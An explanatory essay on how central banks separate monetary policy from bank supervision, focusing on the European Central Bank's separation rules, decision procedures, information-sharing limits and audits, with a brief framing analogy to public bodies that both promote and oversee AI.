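# Functional separation inside central banks, and its use for bodies that both promote and oversee AI

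## Why a central bank would separate two of its own functions

Functional separation means keeping two tasks of one organisation apart, through separate objectives, decision-makers, staff, information or budgets, without splitting it in two. Many central banks set interest rates and also supervise the commercial banks whose profits depend on those rates. The two tasks can conflict, so lawmakers who want one institution to do both have put barriers between them, some legal and some little more than a locked door between offices.

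A government faces a similar choice when one public body promotes artificial intelligence (AI), by funding, buying or helping to export it, and oversees it, by testing, supervising or restricting it for safety. Central banks have dealt with their version of the problem for decades, including during several crises.

### Three tasks in one institution

Monetary policy is a central bank's use of interest rates, lending and asset purchases to keep prices stable. The central bank steers the rate at which commercial banks borrow for very short periods. Households and firms instead pay the rates that commercial banks charge for mortgages and business loans. The economist Karl Whelan points out in *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?* (2012) that a bank short of capital or cash will cut back its lending even when the central bank's rate is low. Rate-setters therefore need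 to know what state the banks are in.

Prudential supervision means checking that individual banks are sound and ordering changes when they are not. Supervisors assess how much risk a bank is taking and whether its cash, managers, internal controls and, above all, capital are adequate for that risk. Capital is the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Emergency liquidity assistance is a central bank loan to a solvent bank that cannot raise cash elsewhere. A solvent bank owns more than it owes, but most of what it owns is long-term loans, which it cannot quickly turn into cash. Anne Sibert (2012), in *Monetary Policy, the Provision of Financial Stability and Banking Supervision*, describes how fear alone can ruin such a bank. If lenders suspect that it is insolvent, they refuse to lend to it or demand very high interest, and a bank that would otherwise have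 survived fails. A central bank can stop such a run by lending as much as the bank needs, and if everyone expects it to do so, the run may never start. But if the bank is in fact insolvent, it does not repay the central bank, and taxpayers bear the loss.

Central banks took on all three tasks largely piecemeal. They ran payment systems and lent in panics long before anyone thought of monetary policy as their main job, and lending in panics gave them a reason to supervise the borrowers. This supervision was light at first. Charles Goodhart (2000) wrote in *The Organisational Structure of Banking Supervision* that one senior official with a handful of staff did the Bank of England's supervision until a banking crisis in 1974 and 1975. Central banks now usually combine the tasks. Fernando Restoy (2018) reported in *Central banks and financial oversight* that central banks supervised commercial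 banks in two thirds of 79 jurisdictions.

### How the tasks conflict

A hypothetical bank illustrates the problem. It holds €100 billion of five-year loans at a fixed 3% a year, with the principal due at the end. It owes depositors €92 billion, which leaves €8 billion of capital. Depositors expect to earn whatever rate the central bank sets, and running costs are €1 billion a year. The rate on new five-year loans is always two percentage points above the central bank's rate, and it determines what a buyer would pay for the old loans.

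| Central bank's rate | Interest earned (€bn) | Interest paid (€bn) | Yearly result after costs (€bn) | Sale value of the loans (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.00 | 0.92 | +1.08 | 100.0 |
| 2% | 3.00 | 1.84 | +0.16 | 95.5 |
| 4% | 3.00 | 3.68 | −1.68 | 87.4 |

Suppose the central bank's interest rate is 1%, inflation rises, and its economists conclude that only a rate of 4% will bring inflation down. At 4%, the commercial bank loses money every year, and its loans would sell for €4.6 billion less than it owes its depositors. Once the depositors notice, they will rush to withdraw their money. If the bank is large, its failure may cause other banks to fail.

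One option is to stop raising the rate at 2%. The supervised bank stays barely profitable and its supervisors avoid a collapse, but inflation persists and everyone's money loses value because supervisory concerns have kept the rate too low.

Concerns about monetary policy can also distort supervision. The central bank raises the rate to 4%, but its leaders worry that a wave of bank closures would choke off credit, so they press the supervisors to be lenient. The supervisors let the bank keep valuing its loans at €100 billion and delay demanding new capital. This leniency is called forbearance. The bank keeps lending with none of its own capital left to lose, and the eventual loss may well be larger. The international standards for supervision published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2024) list forbearance requirements and government-directed lending, when governments use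 them to prop up a weak economy, among policies that may inhibit effective supervision.

Emergency lending gives the central bank another reason to keep the troubled bank open. Once it has lent the bank €10 billion, closing the bank may turn that loan into a loss for the central bank. *The architecture of supervision*, a 2019 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, examines how governments should allocate supervisory powers. Their summary on VoxEU identifies both risks: a central bank might depart from the best monetary policy to protect financial institutions, or supervise too leniently to limit losses on its emergency loans.

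Economists disagree about how often the two functions conflict. Critics of the US Federal Reserve have charged that it delayed raising rates because large banks were weak. Goodhart, who sat for three years on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, could not easily assess the charge and doubted the general argument. In the United States in the 1930s and in Japan after 1991, widespread bank failures coincided with monetary policy that was too tight, so lower rates would have served both goals. Goodhart allowed an exception for central banks that defend a fixed exchange rate. They may need interest rates high enough to endanger their own countries' banks, as several did in Europe in 1992 and 1993 and in Asia in 1997 and 1998.

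The United States came close to the invented case in mid-2008. Inflation was a quarter of a point above the Federal Reserve's 2% objective, and a mechanical rule based on inflation and unemployment would have set interest rates above 5%. The Federal Reserve held them at 2%, partly because its supervisors had reported how fragile the banks were. Within months the financial system was in crisis. Money and Banking's *Why the central bank should be a leading supervisor*, an excerpt from the economist Stephen Cecchetti's 2017 testimony to the US Congress, presents the episode as a success for combining the two functions. Whelan's reasoning supports that reading, because even a central bank that cared only about inflation would have to allow for weak banks, which lend less and so slow the economy.

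That argument weakens the case for separation but does not defeat it. Low rates during a banking crisis could reflect good information or a wish to spare the banks. To tell which, an outsider would have to know what rate-setters with the same information, but no responsibility for the banks, would have chosen. Outsiders can seldom know that about a single decision, which is a reason to care about who decides and what they are accountable for.

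### The case for keeping them together

The main argument for combining the functions is that supervising banks gives a central bank information it needs in a crisis. The best example is from 21 November 1985, when a software error at the Bank of New York erased the records it needed to deliver government bonds to buyers and collect payment. The bank had already paid the sellers, and by evening it was short by nearly $23 billion. The Federal Reserve knew from up-to-date supervisory records that the bank was solvent, so it lent the whole sum and took the entire bank as collateral. The loan was larger than the combined reserves of the US banking system. Money and Banking argues that only a direct supervisor could have known enough to lend so much so fast.

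Whelan offers Anglo Irish Bank as the opposite case. The ECB's Governing Council, its highest decision-making body, approved emergency loans to the bank while the size of its losses was unknown, and left Irish citizens with a debt worth 20% of national income. Whelan acknowledges that ignorance was only part of the problem, since the Irish authorities were reluctant to admit the losses and the ECB had an informal policy of ensuring that the bank's senior creditors were repaid.

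It is less clear how much supervisory information helps in setting interest rates. Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 1999 that confidential supervisory reports improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, thought such information was of limited use most of the time but very important on rare occasions. Similarly, in Goodhart's experience, structural worries about banks affected the committee's thinking for only a few months, in the autumn of 1998.

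Keeping both functions in one institution also speeds up decisions, because a governor can order two departments to agree quickly, whereas separate agencies have to negotiate. When the British bank Northern Rock ran short of cash in 2007, the finance ministry, the central bank and a separate supervisor coordinated badly and decided slowly, and depositors queued to withdraw their money. Merging the supervisor into the central bank would still leave a need for a committee that includes the finance ministry. Goodhart observed in 2000 that central banks could no longer handle any but the smallest rescues without taxpayers' money, so the finance ministry has to be involved wherever the supervisors sit.

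The argument from expertise is that the people a supervisor hires affect which problems it notices. A separate agency that also protects consumers will tend to hire lawyers and spend most of its time on mistreated customers, while a central bank hires economists, who are more likely to notice a danger to the whole system. Goodhart feared that a central bank without its own supervisors might not know what to ask for until it was too late, though he also wondered whether this fear was fanciful.

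### The case for parting them

Critics of combining the two functions also argue that leaders have limited attention. A banking crisis can occupy a governor completely, at the expense of monetary policy, while in quiet times financial stability is neglected. Sibert notes that Jean-Claude Trichet, as president of the ECB, always spoke about monetary policy with enthusiasm but had little to say about financial stability until the autumn of 2008. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, said at Chatham House that leaders of an organisation with several missions put most effort into the one the public notices most. The less visible missions can therefore suffer even if no one intends it.

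A weaker argument for separation is that supervisory failures could damage a central bank's reputation. The public hears about supervisors mainly when a bank collapses, and a central bank that has just missed a failing bank may find it harder to persuade people that it will control inflation. Whelan calls this speculative and observes that the Federal Reserve had serious supervisory failures without any noticeable effect on expected inflation. Ampudia and colleagues add that a separate supervisor would not protect the central bank's reputation, because the central bank would still have to lend in a crisis.

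The objection to concentrated power is harder to answer with evidence because it concerns legitimacy. Parliaments give central banks independence so that politicians cannot push interest rates down before an election. Supervisors and emergency lenders make more political choices about which banks survive, on what terms, and who bears the losses. Sibert would therefore protect rate-setters from dismissal and subject supervisors to much stricter public accountability. Goodhart says that a single large regulator outside the central bank also concentrates unelected power.

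Blinder replies that someone must weigh the two goals against each other, and that one agency will do this better than two agencies pursuing contradictory policies. Restoy describes the risk that, inside one authority, one goal will become subordinate to the other in a way that society would not have chosen. Internal separation is meant to provide the shared information that Blinder's side values while making it harder to sacrifice one goal quietly.

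### Degrees of separation

The widest separation is between independent agencies. Britain chose this in 1997, when a new government moved supervision from the Bank of England to the Financial Services Authority. Most of the supervisors moved together to offices a few miles away and continued doing the same job. Goodhart asked what had changed, since the Bank had already sealed off their old offices from the rest of its building. The most likely answer was that the supervisors' skills, outlook and incentives would diverge from those of the Bank's staff over five or ten years.

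A subsidiary has its own legal identity and board, but the central bank owns it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's current supervisor of banks and insurers, was a subsidiary of the Bank of England from 2013 to 2017.

The statutory committee, a body inside the central bank with one task assigned by law, is closer still. Tucker wanted most members of each Bank of England committee to sit on no other, so that most of the people deciding would answer for a single mission. Sibert's design has separate groups for supervision and financial stability, each with its own chair, and a rate-setting committee drawn mostly from outside the bank's staff.

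The lightest form of separation is a staff wall, where the same leaders make all the decisions but the staff who prepare them work in separate departments, with limits on what they may tell each other. This can stop a junior economist from lobbying a supervisor, but it doesn't constrain a governor who oversees both. Whelan accepted separate departments and a preparatory board at the ECB, whose legal rules now require both. He warned, however, that a strict wall would cut off the flow of information that justified combining the two functions.

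Governments have not converged on any of these models. Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker documented the variety in 1995. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, a survey of 82 jurisdictions, summarised on VoxEU, again found no single preferred model.

### Seven features for comparing arrangements

The legal form is an unreliable guide to how an institution behaves. Goodhart cautions that a central bank often has a large part in supervision even where the law gives the job to someone else. Seven features give a fuller description:

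- Objectives: the goals that the law sets for each function, and which comes first in a clash. Tucker's rules for independent agencies, as Money and Banking summarise them, demand a clear hierarchy wherever there is more than one goal.
- Final decision-maker: the person or body whose vote settles a supervisory matter, and whether the same people also set interest rates.
- Staff and reporting lines: who hires, promotes and directs the supervisors, and whether they share departments with the other side.
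- Information: what may pass between the functions, and who must approve it.
- Budget: who sets it and who can cut it. Before Venezuela's banking crisis of 1994, the supervisory office had 60 staff for more than 150 institutions and about $8,000 a year to spend on each.
- Settlement of disputes: what happens when the two functions disagree, and whether anyone outside learns of it.
- Outside accountability: which parliament, auditor or court can demand an explanation, and from whom.

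### What the Basel Core Principles require

International standards cover several of these features. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards for banking supervision, lists 29 principles in *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024). The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank grade countries against them.

Principle 1, on responsibilities, objectives and powers, requires the law to define the supervisor's objectives and the supervisor to disclose them. The primary objective is the safety and soundness of banks and the banking system. A supervisor may have broader responsibilities only if they are "subordinate to the primary objective and do not conflict with it". Read literally, this fits awkwardly with a central bank whose first duty is stable prices. It makes sense there only if one applies it to the supervisory function and treats monetary policy as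 a separate mandate, which presupposes some separation between the two functions.

Under Principle 2, on independence, neither government nor industry may interfere with the supervisor's operations, and the supervisor has full discretion over decisions on individual banks. Its head serves a minimum term and can be removed early only for misconduct, incapacity or another reason specified in law. The authorities must make the reason for any removal public. The supervisor's funding must pay for enough skilled staff without undermining its autonomy. Its governing body must be structured to avoid "any real or perceived conflicts of interest", and its staff must have rules on conflicts of interest and on the use of information from their work, with sanctions for breaches. The supervisor must also account publicly for how it has pursued its objectives.

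None of this requires a country to take supervision out of its central bank. The Basel Committee's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) permits different approaches as long as supervisors achieve the overriding goals. The two principles also contain no procedure for settling disagreements between supervisors and rate-setters, so each country has had to devise its own.

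## The European Central Bank's separation rules

The euro area's separation rules are unusually detailed. One article of an EU regulation requires the ECB to keep supervision separate from monetary policy, and a nine-article ECB decision sets out who reports to whom and who may see which figures. Both had to comply with a treaty that leaves formal power over supervision with the body that sets interest rates.

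### Why the ECB became a supervisor

National authorities supervised the euro area's banks until 2014. During the debt crisis that began around 2010, weak banks and indebted governments weakened each other. Investors who doubted that a government could pay its debts also doubted the banks that relied on its support, and rescuing those banks added to the government's debts. To break this cycle, euro area leaders announced on 29 June 2012 that their joint rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could put capital directly into troubled banks once the euro area had an effective common supervisor involving the ECB.

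Regulation 1024/2013 made the ECB a bank supervisor. Its preamble, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2012)511* (2013) reproduces, gives the reasons for choosing the ECB. Coordination between national supervisors had not been enough in the crisis. The ECB already had expertise in financial stability, and many national central banks already supervised banks. The EU's treaties also let governments give the ECB specific supervisory tasks by unanimous vote, without a treaty amendment.

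The German government insisted on strict separation. Benoît Cœuré (2013), then on the ECB's Executive Board, addressed the familiar worries about low interest rates and lenient lending in a speech titled *Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision*. He considered the research inconclusive but took the concerns "extremely seriously", and called for procedures that would strictly limit the Governing Council's role in supervision.

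Cœuré also wanted supervisors and rate-setters to keep sharing information, saying that "separation does not mean isolation". Bank loans made up almost two thirds of the financing of euro area companies, against just over a quarter in the United States, so the ECB's rate-setters had more to learn from supervisors than their American counterparts did.

### The limit set by the Treaty

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises only two decision-making bodies at the ECB, the Governing Council and the Executive Board. The Executive Board's six members, including the president, run the institution from day to day and also sit on the Governing Council. A regulation cannot amend a treaty, so lawmakers in 2013 could not create a third decision-making body.

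The Supervisory Board is an "internal body" of the European Central Bank. It plans and carries out supervision and writes complete draft decisions, but a draft binds a bank only once it has passed through the Governing Council. The Executive Board has no power over supervisory decisions, although it manages the staff who prepare them. Countries outside the euro can join the supervisory system even though their governors have no seat on the Governing Council. A separate procedure lets these countries register disagreement.

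Lawmakers tried to give the Supervisory Board some independence through its membership. In 2025 it had 27 voting members: a Chair, a Vice-Chair, four representatives of the ECB and one member for each of 21 countries. The ECB proposes a Chair after an open selection, the European Parliament approves the candidate, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, appoints them. The Chair serves a single five-year term, works full time and may not belong to the Governing Council. Ministers can remove a Chair only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and only if the ECB proposes it and Parliament agrees. The Governing Council appoints the four ECB representatives, who may not do work directly related to monetary policy.

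The two bodies still overlap. The Vice-Chair comes from the Executive Board and therefore also votes on interest rates. The membership list in the ECB's annual report for 2025 also includes a central banker for each of the 21 countries. In 15 countries, the central banker is the only representative. In the other six, including Germany, a central banker accompanies the member from a separate supervisory authority, and the two share one vote. A governor who votes on interest rates may therefore be the boss of someone who votes on supervision.

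### Separate objectives, meetings and staff

Article 25 of the Regulation, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, sets out the separation principle in five paragraphs. When the ECB supervises banks, the first paragraph requires it to pursue only supervisory objectives, which are the safety of banks and the stability of the financial system.

Under the second paragraph of Article 25, supervision may "neither interfere with, nor be determined by" monetary policy. In the invented case of the bank with €100 billion of old loans, the first ban would stop supervisors from using their position to hold the interest rate at 2%, and the second would stop the central bank's leaders from asking supervisors to overlook the bank's losses so that credit keeps flowing. But both bans apply only to supervisory tasks, so Article 25 does not prevent rate-setters from choosing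 2% themselves because they worry about banks. Only their treaty duty to keep prices stable restrains that choice.

The same paragraph requires the ECB to have separate staff with separate reporting lines, and to report to Parliament and the Council of the EU on how it has complied.

Paragraph 4 requires the ECB to differentiate completely between the Governing Council's two roles, with strictly separate meetings and agendas. Under the ECB's rules of procedure, set out in the *Decision of the European Central Bank of 19 February 2004* (2004) and its later amendments, the Supervisory Board proposes the agenda for a supervisory meeting. The Executive Board draws it up and sends out the documents at least eight days ahead, except in emergencies. Separate agendas make it harder to trade a supervisory concession for a monetary one in a single discussion. But the same governors attend both kinds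 of meeting, so a governor who learns at a supervisory meeting that a bank is in trouble will still know it when voting on interest rates.

Paragraph 3 requires the ECB to publish internal rules on secrecy and the exchange of information. The Governing Council adopted these rules in Decision ECB/2014/39 in September 2014, seven weeks before the ECB began to supervise. The Decision also divides authority over the ECB's supervisory staff. They answer to the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board on the substance of their work, such as whether a bank needs more capital, which the Decision calls functional reporting. They answer to the Executive Board on organisation, personnel and administration. The Executive Board decides how the ECB divides its departments, after consulting the Chair and Vice-Chair.

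Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through an annual fee that may not exceed its cost, and the ECB must show the spending separately in its accounts. These rules keep supervision from being funded with money meant for other tasks. But the Governing Council still sets the supervision budget, on a proposal from the Executive Board, and the heads of supervision have only a right to be consulted.

In 2014 the ECB set up four directorates-general for supervision and a secretariat for the Supervisory Board. By 2026, three directorates-general supervised individual banks, dividing them by business model, according to The Brussels Times' *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks* (2026).

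Other departments serve both monetary policy and supervision, which Article 3(4) of the Decision permits to avoid duplication. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017), a review of the ECB's first years as a supervisor, listed administration, IT, communication, personnel, budget, internal audit and the legal service. Sharing IT staff carries little risk, but a lawyer's opinion may influence decisions on both sides. The ECB therefore has a supervisory law division that reports to the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board. However, other divisions of the legal service, which report to a member of the Executive Board, have handled some questions about the Regulation.

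Shared services are also exempt from Article 6, which restricts the exchange of confidential information between the two functions. A lawyer can therefore receive files from supervisors and from monetary economists without asking the Executive Board each time. The Commission's staff read the exemption narrowly and held that shared services still may not pass one side's assessments to the other, though the Decision itself is less clear on this.

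### A capital decision on one bank

To see how the non-objection procedure works, suppose that a large bank has lent heavily to property developers. After its yearly review, the bank's joint supervisory team, which combines ECB staff with national supervisors, concludes that the bank should hold more capital and drafts a decision requiring this. Specialist departments at the ECB check the draft for quality and consistency.

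The bank must have a chance to comment before the decision becomes final. The ECB may base its decision only on objections that the bank has been able to answer, and it must give reasons. If delay could seriously damage the financial system, the ECB may issue a provisional decision first and hear the bank afterwards.

The draft then goes to the Supervisory Board, which can approve it, change it or send it back. The Board decides by simple majority, and the Chair has the casting vote in a tie. The ECB's rules for the Board require two thirds of the voting members to take part. The Board settles most matters in writing. Its members normally have at least five working days to respond, and any three of them can force a discussion at the next meeting.

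If the Board's members receive the final draft on Monday 5 October 2026, they can approve it by Monday 12 October. The same day, the Board sends the draft and a note explaining the reasons to the Governing Council, and sends the draft to the national authority concerned. The Governing Council has at most ten working days to object. If it has not objected by Monday 26 October, the draft becomes an ECB decision without the Council voting for it. The Governing Council's secretary signs the decision, and the ECB notifies the bank.

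The procedure can move faster when the Governing Council handles a supervisory draft in writing, because it then has at most five working days, which in the example would end on 19 October. *Decision (EU) 2015/716 of the European Central Bank* (2015) adapted the written procedure to supervisory business. Five members must now object to force a meeting on a supervisory draft, compared with three for other business. In an emergency the Supervisory Board sets a shorter deadline of up to 48 hours.

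This arrangement gives the Supervisory Board much more influence than its legal status suggests. Governing Council members who oppose a draft have only two weeks to organise. The Council cannot rewrite the draft, and it must explain any objection in writing, "in particular stating monetary policy concerns". However, the Regulation does not confine objections to monetary policy, so the Council may reject a draft because it disagrees with the supervisors about the bank concerned.

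The bank has a month to ask for a review by the Administrative Board of Review, which consists of five experts from outside both the ECB and the national supervisors. The experts give an opinion within two months. The Supervisory Board must then submit a new draft, and the Governing Council has another ten working days to object. The capital requirement normally applies in the meantime. The bank may also go to the EU's Court of Justice, with or without a review.

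The non-objection procedure does not cover macroprudential measures, which protect the financial system as a whole. An example is an extra capital buffer for every bank in a country where lending is growing too fast. National authorities set most of these buffers, and the ECB may only make them stricter. For macroprudential measures, the Governing Council can amend a proposal from the Supervisory Board, request one, or act without one if the Supervisory Board does not supply it. When a national authority announces a measure, the Governing Council has three working days to decide whether to object. Such buffers affect lending across a whole economy, much as interest rates do, so the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, has the most discretion where supervision and monetary policy overlap most.

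### When the Governing Council objects

If the Governing Council objected to the capital decision, the case could go to the mediation panel that Article 25(5) requires. Only a national supervisor that the objection concerns and that disagrees about it can start the process. The bank has no right to do so, and the Supervisory Board cannot act until a national supervisor asks. *Regulation (EU) No 673/2014 of the European Central Bank* (2014) sets the deadlines. If everyone used all the time available, the case would run as follows.

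| Step | Last working day, counted from the objection |
|---|---|
| National supervisor asks for mediation | 5 |
| Supervisory Board files the request | 10 |
| Panel appoints a case committee | 15 |
| Case committee submits a draft opinion | 25 |
| Panel gives its opinion | 30 |
| Supervisory Board may submit a new draft | 40 |
| Governing Council may object to the new draft | 50 |

The process could take ten weeks, although the chairs of the panel and of the Supervisory Board can shorten several of the steps in urgent cases. Each country appoints one panel member from the Governing Council or the Supervisory Board. The Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board presides without being a member. Two thirds of the members must be present, each has one vote, and a simple majority decides. In a tie, the longest-serving member has the casting vote, or the oldest of them if several have served equally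 long. The case committee consists of the Vice-Chair and four panel members, none from the countries that asked for mediation.

Article 25 makes the mediation panel responsible for resolving disagreements, but its opinions bind neither the Supervisory Board nor the Governing Council. Binding opinions would have given the final decision to a body that the Treaty does not recognise. The panel can delay and embarrass the Governing Council, though the embarrassment would be limited because the panel's proceedings are confidential unless the Governing Council allows the president to publish the outcome. By the time of the Commission's 2017 review, the Governing Council had never objected to a draft, so the panel had nothing to mediate.

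### An economist's request for supervisory data

The two functions exchange information far more often than they have disputes. For example, an economist on the monetary side may want to know whether banks will pass a cut in interest rates on to borrowers. Weak banks may not, so the economist wants to see what the supervisors know. Whether the supervisors can share it depends on exactly what the economist requests.

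| Request | Category in the Decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital of all large euro area banks | Aggregated information | Supervisors may share it |
| Capital and bad loans of each bank, without names | Anonymised supervisory reports | Supervisors must share them |
| The same figures with names | Raw data | Supervisors must share them once the Executive Board approves |
| The supervisors' view of which banks are too weak to lend | Assessment | Supervisors must withhold it unless the Executive Board expressly authorises its release |

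In every case the economist's side must show a "need to know", meaning that it cannot do its job without the information. Other EU laws on secrecy still apply. The totals count as aggregated only if they contain no information about individual banks and no sensitive information about decisions in preparation.

Raw data are figures that banks have reported and statisticians have checked, or that the ECB has generated in its own work. They include the two standard sets of reports that European banks file, COREP on capital and FINREP on accounts. Once the banks' names are removed, these reports need no approval from the Executive Board. Removing the names may give the largest banks little protection, because the ECB directly supervised only 113 banking groups at the start of 2025 and an expert could recognise some of them by size.

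The rules are strictest for assessments because an assessment contains a judgement about a bank and may suggest what to do about it. If supervisors write that three banks could not survive higher rates, they come close to recommending a rate. Article 6(3) therefore requires the economist's side to do its own independent analysis of whatever it receives and to base its decisions solely on that analysis. The restrictions also apply in the other direction, so a supervisor needs the same express authorisation to read the economists' unpublished recommendation on interest rates.

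Under Article 5, the function that owns a document sets its confidentiality level and, as a rule, decides who may see it. For a document at the highest level, a senior manager in the department that wrote it must approve each reader. The rules for the next level down are looser, so that staff can take over a colleague's work without delay.

If the supervisors refuse the economist's request and the monetary side disputes the refusal, the Executive Board decides. The Board is hardly neutral, because all six of its members help to set interest rates and only one, the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, also sits on the supervisory side. The Chair of the Supervisory Board, who answers publicly for supervision, is not on the Executive Board. The Decision requires the Executive Board to respect the principle of separation, be consistent and record its rulings, but does not require it to publish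 them.

The Executive Board decides partly because the Treaty leaves only one alternative, the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates. The Board can let the economist read a supervisory assessment, but it cannot order supervisors to change one. Still, supervisors who expect rate-setters to read their assessments may write them with that audience in mind.

In an emergency, Article 8 lifts the ordinary restrictions and requires each function to send the other, without delay, any confidential information relevant to its work on that emergency. The Decision defines an emergency by reference to the EU's banking directive, which covers, roughly, disturbances that could threaten market liquidity and financial stability. If the property lender in the earlier example began to lose deposits so fast that other banks were at risk, supervisors would have to tell the monetary side what they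 knew about it, including names and assessments. They would not have to wait for a request or for the Executive Board. The article does not specify who declares that an emergency has begun or ended, which matters because separation is weakest when the two functions are most likely to conflict.

### Delegating routine decisions

Because of the Treaty's limit, all of the ECB's supervisory decisions went to the Governing Council, about 1,500 in 2015 and 1,835 in 2016. Many were minor, such as whether a new director at a bank's subsidiary was fit for the job. National supervisors complained that they had to prepare positions on matters that their own middle managers used to settle.

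*Decision (EU) 2017/933 of the European Central Bank* (2016) allows the bank to delegate supervisory decisions to managers. It relies on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that an institution may delegate some of its powers if it could not otherwise cope with the number of decisions. Under the framework, which took effect in June 2017, the Supervisory Board proposes which type of decision to delegate and on what criteria, and the Governing Council adopts the proposal by not objecting. The Executive Board then names the managers who may decide.

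The ECB first let managers decide on the suitability of bank directors and on minor changes to the list of banks it supervises directly. Managers may approve a director, but only the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council may reject one or decide cases that involve criminal proceedings or certain larger banks. In February 2026, the Governing Council did not object to a further proposal, which allows managers to decide on some mergers, divisions and acquisitions of large holdings (ECB, 2026).

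Delegation has greatly reduced the Governing Council's workload. Of the 2,549 supervisory decisions that the ECB took in 2025, managers took 1,395 (55%), and the other 1,154 went through the non-objection procedure. Delegation was meant to save time, but it has also removed the Council, which sets interest rates, from the decisions that managers take. The Council still decides what to delegate, so it could take these decisions back, and the Executive Board still chooses the managers.

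### Changes up to December 2026

The central rules have been stable. Article 25 appears unchanged since 2013. EUR-Lex lists Decision ECB/2014/39 as in force, and the ECB does not seem to have amended it. Most of the changes have concerned speed. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision* (2025) describes further reforms for 2026, which are meant to simplify supervisors' work and also cover decisions on capital.

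*Decision (EU) 2024/2023 of the European Central Bank* (2024) amended the rules of procedure again in July 2024. The Supervisory Board used to send the Governing Council the record of each meeting as soon as the Board had adopted it, and now does so "on a regular basis". The amendment also removed some obsolete provisions on voting and bank licences.

More important for separation, the same amendment lets the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, previously limited to one five-year term, serve a second, as long as it ends no later than the Vice-Chair's time on the Executive Board. The Governing Council proposes the second term, and ministers and the European Parliament must agree to it. A Vice-Chair who wants a second term therefore needs the Governing Council's support, while also chairing the mediation panel that would have to examine the Governing Council's objections.

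## Audits of the ECB's separation and the dispute over its strictness

Two EU institutions have checked how the ECB applies its separation rules. The first was the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, which examined the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the system in which the ECB and national authorities jointly supervise banks. *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) found that the ECB applied the principle of separation, but with weaknesses in how it shared staff, money and managers between the two functions. The auditors could say much less about individual decisions because the ECB would not show them the files.

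### Limits of the audit

The auditors interviewed senior supervisory staff, read internal documents and sent a questionnaire to national supervisors and large banks. They judged the ECB against the Regulation, its internal rules and the Basel Core Principles, among other standards.

The European Court of Auditors may examine only the operational efficiency of the ECB's management, and the two institutions disagreed about what that includes. The ECB refused to hand over documents it considered outside the Court's remit, including the Supervisory Board's decisions and minutes. It supplied tables of procedural steps and dates for 16 decisions the auditors had sampled, but not the underlying files. The auditors received no information about how the ECB put separation into practice and checked that staff complied, other than the published Decision of 2014. They had to rely on the ECB's assurance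 that the Governing Council held separate meetings with separate agendas.

The audit is therefore better evidence about the ECB's organisation than about its decisions. National ministers regretted the disagreement over access but did not take sides, as the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 29/2016* (2017) record.

### How much the Governing Council can review

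The auditors counted 1,450 supervisory decisions between November 2014 and November 2015. Nearly half, 661, concerned the suitability of bank directors and managers. Another 216 settled whether the ECB or a national authority should supervise a bank directly, and 119 followed from the yearly reviews that set banks' capital requirements. All 1,450 went to the Governing Council because the ECB had not yet begun to delegate decisions.

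With about 250 working days in a year, that is almost six drafts a day. Each stays open for up to ten working days, so nearly 60 could be waiting at once. A governor who spent one hour on each draft would need 36 forty-hour weeks a year, on top of running a national central bank and setting interest rates. The Supervisory Board's Chair said publicly in January 2016 that the Governing Council could not look into every detail and "has to trust the Supervisory Board". Some decisions had not reached the Chair either.

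Governors could still have chosen which drafts to read. Reading the 119 decisions from yearly reviews, which have the most direct effect on how much banks can lend, would have taken three weeks at an hour each. Given the volume of drafts, the Governing Council cannot have examined most of them closely, but it could have influenced the few that mattered for monetary policy.

Delegation has changed this less than its scale suggests. In 2025, 1,154 drafts still went through the non-objection procedure, only about a fifth fewer than in the first year, although the two counts may not be exactly comparable. The total number of decisions has grown since that first year.

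### Shared services and the budget

The auditors went through the departments that serve both functions and asked what could go wrong in each.

| Shared service | Separate division for supervision | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | No | The two functions compete for resources and priority |
| Information technology | No | The functions compete for resources and need different systems |
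| Communication | No | If the functions disagree, one press team may steer both towards a message that neither wants |
| Personnel, budget and organisation | No | The Executive Board controls the hiring, promotion and dismissal of staff who answer to the Supervisory Board's Chair for their work |
| Internal audit | Very limited | A ranking of risks across the whole ECB may push supervisory risks down the list |
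| Legal services | Yes, up to deputy director-general | One function may dominate legal advice that concerns both |

The auditors criticised the ECB for not analysing the risks of these conflicts in any of the services, not monitoring compliance, and having no specific safeguards beyond the 2014 Decision and its general ethics rules. They did not report that any of the conflicts had happened.

Internal audit is the most concrete example. In March 2013 the internal audit department estimated that it needed at least 16 full-time staff to audit the new supervisory function. The Governing Council approved seven posts over two years, which also had to cover statistics, and the department received no explanation. The reason may have been thrift, since the ECB was then recruiting about 1,000 supervisors. But the decision left the ECB's main internal check on supervision short of staff, and the body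 that made it also sets interest rates.

The auditors had a similar concern about the whole supervisory budget, because the heads of supervision are only consulted on it. A committee of experts from national central banks advises the Governing Council on spending for both functions. Neither that committee nor the ECB's finance department reports to the Chair. The Supervisory Board is therefore responsible for supervision but does not control the money and staff it needs. Many of those staff work for national authorities, which in March 2016 provided the equivalent of 846 full-time staff for the teams that supervise large banks, compared with 455 from the ECB.

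Supervisors thought the auditors' concerns were excessive. In the speech *Faraway or close?*, Angeloni (2017), then a member of the Supervisory Board, argued that shared services cannot endanger separation because they provide only basic technical support and do not affect the content of policy. This argument works well for buildings and computers but is weak for legal advice, since the European Commission found later that year that both functions often used the Legal Service's opinions in making policy.

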